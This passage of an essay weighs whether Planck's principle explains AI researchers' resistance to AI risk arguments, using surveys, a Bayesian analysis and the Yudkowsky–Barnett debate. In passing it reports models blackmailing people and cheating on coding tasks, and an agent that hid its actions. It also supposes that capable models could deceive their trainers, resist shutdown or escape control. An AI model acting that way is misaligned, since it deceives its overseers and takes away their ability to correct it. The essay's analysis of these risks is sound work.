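If no researchers had changed their minds, newcomers' and veterans' support for safety research should now differ by at least 26 points. Grace and colleagues asked people how long they had worked in their area of AI (the median was five years), but they do not report support for safety research by career length, or extinction estimates by age, career length or citations.

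Neither time in the field nor number of citations had a significant effect on when survey respondents expected high-level machine intelligence. In a smaller sample of 369 respondents, most of the factors examined (gender, region, number of citations, the year they started their PhD, and whether they worked in industry) made little difference to their views of its overall outcome. This counts against the idea that senior researchers are especially resistant, but people with at least 1,000 citations responded at only 69 percent of the average rate, so the most eminent sceptics could be missing.

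Having thought about the issue mattered somewhat more. Respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median extinction risk of 9 percent, compared with 5 percent for those who had thought little about them. Grace and colleagues point out that worry may cause the thinking instead of the other way round. They also report a much larger gap on the question about long-run outcomes, with 71 percent of the first group giving an extremely bad outcome more than a 10 percent chance, but that figure is hard to reconcile with the 5 percent median they report for the same group.

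An earlier poll did concentrate on senior people. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni asked fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a title given to established researchers, when they expected superintelligence. Of the 80 who replied, more than 90 percent said it was over 25 years away or would never come. Etzioni concluded that experts did not see a threat. Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe objected in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that he had not addressed Bostrom's actual argument. A researcher can expect superintelligence in 40 years and still think it dangerous. Etzioni also did not poll junior researchers for comparison.

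### Do sceptics know the arguments?

Severin Field used a survey to test another explanation, that many researchers reject AI risk arguments because they do not know them. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at NeurIPS, and 111 experts (about 10 percent) took part. He asked how well they knew several AI safety concepts, including "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different aims would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on.

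Sixty-three percent of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, and 21 percent knew it well or fairly well. (The paper's abstract wrongly gives 21 percent as the share who had heard of it at all.) Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 percent agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 percent of those unfamiliar with the term.

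Severin Field calls the link between unfamiliarity and lack of concern strong, but his figures suggest it is modest. Knowing about instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with believing that catastrophic risks are overstated, so each accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in the other. Some of this correlation may come from the ten or so AI safety researchers in the sample, most of whom he recruited through a safety fellowship. They are worried and know the vocabulary, and may have learned it because of their worry.

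Sceptics make a similar complaint about people who worry about AI risk. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 55 percent of those asked thought that people's concerns about future AI risks were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research.

Severin Field also tried to change participants' minds by randomly giving each of them one of four short readings. Three were warnings about advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. He compared their opinions before and after, and concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. This is the nearest thing to a direct test of Planck's complaint that other scientists would not listen to his arguments, but it is weak. Only 87 people, about 22 per group, reached the questions after the reading, so Field could have missed a moderate effect. The readings also took only a few minutes, so the results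 can't show what years of argument might do. He recorded participants' years of experience but does not report whether more experienced people were harder to persuade.

### The missing data

Deaths played no visible part in these changes of opinion. Ng and LeCun, the sceptics whom journalists quoted most in 2015, are still active, and the best-known converts changed their minds while their leading opponents were still arguing with them. There is little evidence beyond these cases. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024, but its *FAQ* still listed the results as "coming soon" in October 2025. The published figures therefore end in October 2023, before three years of rapid progress and before incidents like the one Christiano described.

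The larger gap in the evidence is that each AI Impacts survey takes a new sample of authors. The same total could result whether thousands of researchers changed their minds in both directions or none did. To separate changes of mind from turnover, a survey would have to ask the same researchers the same question every few years and keep track of those who leave the field. *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* describes the Forecasting Research Institute's effort to question a fixed group of experts repeatedly, but the panel started in 2025, too late to record what its members thought before ChatGPT.

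## What researchers' resistance says about whether the risk arguments are true

Even a complete record of who changed their minds would not settle whether the AI risk arguments are right. Planck's principle seems to justify giving many experts' resistance to these arguments little weight, because experts resist new truths. A stronger version of this reasoning treats the resistance as a sign that the arguments are true.

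### Who reasons this way

People on either side of the AI risk debate rarely quote Planck. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and best-known advocates of the AI risk arguments, quotes Planck's sentence in *Faster Than Science* (2008) and jokes that it makes the power of science depend on "the good taste of grad students", but his example is a disputed interpretation of quantum mechanics, not AI. Hinton's 2017 remark about funerals was about back-propagation. Prominent sceptics don't seem to have used the line.

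The same reasoning is easier to find in different wording. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, comes closest to Planck in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021). He writes that even if AI safety researchers are a small minority, this is not evidence about the danger, because most scientists were also wrong about continental drift and quantum mechanics shortly before opinion shifted.

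Yampolskiy also models his definition of "AI risk denial" on climate-change denial, and he compares the AI industry with tobacco companies that called cigarettes safe. He concedes that "skepticism" is a fairer word for doubts about superintelligent systems, since nobody can test systems that do not exist yet. The comparison with climate science is still misleading. Climate scientists agree about warming they have measured, whereas the consensus Yampolskiy cites is mainly among AI safety researchers, some of whom, like Krueger, chose the field because they were already worried.

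Krueger makes a milder version of the argument in *Facing AI extinction* (2023), a comment article for *New Scientist*. After ten years in the field, he concluded that researchers dismissed the risk mainly for "cultural and historical" reasons. By 2012, he writes, several rounds of hype had come to nothing, and most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded in replicating human intelligence and were working on narrower tasks, such as autonomous driving. When outsiders raised the question again, researchers dismissed them as ignorant without knowing the arguments.

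If Krueger is right that the researchers dismissed the arguments without weighing them, their dismissals are weak evidence about whether the arguments are true. Discounting the dismissals removes a reason for doubt without giving any reason to believe that AI will escape human control.

### Resistance as evidence

Planck's principle is about true ideas that meet resistance. Experts also resist false ideas, as Planck did when he attacked energetics, so resistance to an idea does not show that it is true. This is easy to forget because historians of science write much more about Wegener than about the many outsiders who were wrong.

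Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability, describes how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. The change depends on how likely the evidence would be if the belief were true, compared with how likely it would be if the belief were false.

Imagine 100 radical ideas, of which 20 are true. Someone who knows nothing else about one of these ideas should give it a 20 percent chance of being true. Suppose that experts resist 80 percent of the true ideas and 95 percent of the false ones. They then resist 16 true ideas and 76 false ones, or 92 in total. Of the ideas that meet resistance, 16 out of 92 are true, so the chance falls from 20 to about 17 percent. In general:

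chance that a resisted idea is true = (p × t) ÷ (p × t + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the chance before anyone knows how experts reacted, t is the share of true radical ideas that experts resist, and f is the share of false ones. These are some results for a starting belief of 20 percent:

| True ideas resisted (t) | False ideas resisted (f) | Belief after learning of the resistance |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 95% | 7% |
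| 80% | 95% | 17% |
| 95% | 95% | 20% |
| 95% | 80% | 23% |

Resistance is uninformative only if experts reject true and false ideas equally often. It would count in an idea's favour only if they rejected true ideas more often than false ones, which would make them worse than chance as judges. Planck's complaint, even if entirely fair, is only that experts often reject true ideas. When they reject most ideas, true or false, as in the example with rates of 80 and 95 percent, their resistance is weak evidence against an idea but their acceptance is strong evidence for it. Experts in that example accept four true ideas and four false ones, so their acceptance would raise the probability that an idea is true from 20 to 50 percent.

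Nobody has measured these rates. The studies of Darwinism and plate tectonics can't be used to estimate f, because they include only theories that scientists eventually accepted. The surveys show that machine-learning researchers are divided and that most want more safety research. The evidence to weigh is this whole pattern, rather than a simple rejection of the AI risk arguments.

A 17 percent chance of catastrophe would also be far too high to ignore. The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that wrongly dismissing a catastrophic risk would do so much harm that the case for dismissing it must meet a much higher standard than the case for taking it seriously. This is an argument about how to act, and it doesn't show that the risk arguments are true. Yampolskiy takes similar reasoning too far when he multiplies "even a tiniest probability" by the infinite value of the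 universe. By that reasoning, no evidence could justify dismissing a possible cause of extinction, however far-fetched.

### Why researchers might resist

The values of t and f depend on why experts resist. A researcher who would have rejected the arguments whether or not they were sound provides no evidence about them, while one who checked the reasoning and found a mistake provides a good deal. Six possible causes lead to different predictions:

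| Cause | What to expect if it is the main one |
|---|---|
| Age | Older researchers worry less than younger ones |
| Reputation tied to past work | The people who invented today's methods worry least |
| Pay and employer | Researchers in industry worry less than those in universities |
| Unfamiliarity with the arguments | People change their minds after studying them |
| Memory of failed AI forecasts | Worry increases as AI succeeds |
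| Reasoned disagreement | Sceptics reject particular steps and respond to evidence about them |

Age is a poor explanation for researchers' resistance, since the surveys found little connection between career stage and concern. Reputation is a somewhat better one. Krueger suggests in his memoir, *Diary of a Doomer*, that the pioneers of deep learning were finally succeeding, and worrying about AI would have "rained on their parade". But Hinton, Bengio and LeCun all had that reason to resist the risk arguments, and only LeCun still resists them.

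Yampolskiy quotes Upton Sinclair's remark that it is hard to get a man to understand something when his salary depends on not understanding it. After he and a co-author published a paper in 2016 on how someone might deliberately create a malevolent AI, some senior researchers contacted them, worried that it might affect research funding. Money therefore affects what some researchers want others to say in public. It explains less about what they believe, since working in industry made little difference to survey respondents' views. The comparison with tobacco companies also fits poorly, because the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the 2023 statement on extinction.

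Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, calls explanations based on self-interest "too glib" in *ASI existential risk* (2025). He points out that many prominent people who worry about AI have given up fortunes they could have made by building it, and that sceptics have a much stronger interest in staying alive than in getting rich.

Severin Field's survey found that unfamiliarity was common but only modestly related to doubt, and his short readings had no clear effect. Yampolskiy adds that skill in building AI is not expertise in its safety, just as an expert on cement need not know where to put the emergency exits. Nielsen gives the example of Admiral William Leahy, who told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off, "and I speak as an expert in explosives". Leahy's expertise was in conventional explosives, and there were physicists who understood nuclear ones,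 but nobody has yet worked on a superintelligence.

Unlike the other causes of resistance that aren't arguments, the memory of failed forecasts is partly a good reason for doubt. Researchers whose field has repeatedly overestimated its progress should distrust the next bold prediction. But that memory explains doubts about timing better than doubts about danger, since ChatGPT led researchers to change their forecasts without making them more worried.

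### The sceptics' case

Some sceptics know the arguments well and reject them for stated reasons. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) responds to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI systems trained by anything like current methods will develop preferences alien to people's and, once powerful enough, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences.

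Barnett and colleagues want a theory that makes testable predictions about today's systems. They do not demand to see a hostile superintelligence first. Yudkowsky and Soares think a chatbot's friendliness reveals little about its real aims, because its developers trained it to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this reasoning to suspecting that a co-worker who brings in homemade cookies is plotting to poison the office, which is possible but implausible without specific evidence.

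Yudkowsky and Soares list bad behaviour by real models, including blackmail and regular cheating on coding tasks. Barnett and colleagues reply that such behaviour is rare and distinctly human, so it hardly supports a theory of alien motives.

Barnett and colleagues also dispute the book's comparison of AI training with evolution. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody can predict what a trained AI will want, just as nobody could have predicted that natural selection would give people a taste for ice cream. Barnett and colleagues answer that natural selection works only on the genome, which contains nothing a person learns in life, whereas training adjusts every connection in a neural network directly. They think training is more like an upbringing. A child raised where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably think so too.

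The two sides also disagree about whether developers can learn from their mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares say safety measures must work on the first try, because a superintelligence that wanted to kill everyone would succeed. Barnett and colleagues see a long continuum between powerless systems and unstoppable ones, and give Microsoft as an example from the middle. They expect developers to find and fix problems along the way, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* also describes AI as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

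When the essay by Barnett and colleagues appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader replied that some dangers would not show up, or would be trivially easy to counter, until systems were very capable. A model that can't work out how to deceive its trainers won't deceive them, but it might once it is more capable. Another reader pointed out that motives need not be alien to be dangerous, since a selfish human with superhuman intelligence would be dangerous too. This is a good answer to the point about human-like misbehaviour, because an AI that blackmails people does harm even if its reasons are recognizably human.

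The first reply is logically sound, but if dangerous and safe systems would behave alike at this stage, then bad behaviour by today's models can't be evidence of danger any more than good behaviour can be evidence of safety. Advocates who count blackmail in a test as support for their view therefore have to count the much more common good behaviour at least slightly against it. Barnett and colleagues' argument has a similar problem. Developers can only fix failures they notice, so the argument becomes weaker whenever a model conceals what it is doing, as the agent in Christiano's lecture did.

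Nielsen attributes the disagreement mainly to different, sincerely held assumptions. To find them, he imagines a member of a doomsday cult asking a superintelligent system to help kill most of humanity. Sceptics can answer that developers will train such systems to refuse, that there may be no technology deadly enough, or that institutions will respond to new threats as they have before. Nielsen thinks the last reply is the best and will hold in the short term, but that it fails if capabilities advance faster than institutions can adapt.

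He thinks the fundamental danger is the power superintelligence would give people, not the chance that it escapes their control. He believes many people find a rogue AI implausible and so mistakenly dismiss all existential risk from AI. A researcher can therefore reject the arguments about losing control of AI and still have good reason to fear a catastrophe.

### The same charge against the advocates

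Risk advocates also have reputations and early theories to defend. Yudkowsky was arguing about the dangers of AI long before today's language models existed. According to Barnett and colleagues, he and Soares predicted neither these models nor how easy it would be to make them behave in a friendly way, yet say that their theories fit the new evidence. A sceptic could say that they, like Planck's opponents, are holding on to old theories despite new evidence.

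Money and isolation may affect advocates' judgment too. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports criticism of the AI Impacts survey's funding links to effective altruism, a movement that has increasingly focused on AI as a threat to humanity. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* says that researchers who expect human-level AI soon are reluctant to spend time writing papers, so fewer outsiders check their work. Yampolskiy acknowledges that he would benefit if the field of AI safety flourished. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, for their part, founded the AI company Mechanize, and their essay begins by saying that critics think their work will destroy the world.

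Holding firm under criticism is no guide to who is right either. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* quotes Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, saying in late 2025 that the idea of imminent human-level AI was "now effectively proven wrong". The advocates did not give way, and they were right not to on the question of timing, since the rapid progress of 2026 has made Krishnan's verdict look premature. But faster progress does not show whether such systems would escape control.

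### Forecasts, policies and time

Planck was describing theories that experiments could test. Edge's *Science Advances By Funerals* points out that physicists took quantum theory seriously because a surprising experimental result made it necessary, not because its opponents died. The AI risk arguments are largely forecasts about systems that nobody has built, and Krueger notes that no safe experiment can establish whether an AI would kill everyone. If people heed the warnings and nothing happens, the warnings may look like a false alarm.

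Advocates usually attach policies to these forecasts. Yampolskiy, for example, suggests considering a temporary moratorium on research into human-level AI. A researcher might accept that the risk is real and still oppose a moratorium because it would delay useful technology or be impossible to enforce. No future discovery about AI would show that this researcher had weighed those costs wrongly.

Planck also assumed that scientists could wait for a new generation to accept a new theory. Yudkowsky quotes Planck but regards the wait as a failure. In his short story *The Failures of Eld Science*, a teacher criticizes the scientists of an earlier age for thinking it acceptable to take thirty years to solve a problem, and for discarding wrong theories only once a new generation of students had grown up with the replacement. In *The Problem*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which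 Yudkowsky co-founded, says it would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. If the strongest AI risk arguments are right and nobody acts on them in time, humanity will die out before a new generation can grow up to accept them.

In a field of constant size where careers last 40 years, less than 8 percent of members would be replaced in three years. Machine learning can change faster. If the number of conference authors kept growing as it did between 2015 and 2021, it would more than double in three years, and over half the authors would be new. The average opinion could therefore shift quickly without anyone changing their mind. But few newcomers run AI companies or write the laws that govern them, so if forecasts this short are right, people already in charge will make most of the important decisions.
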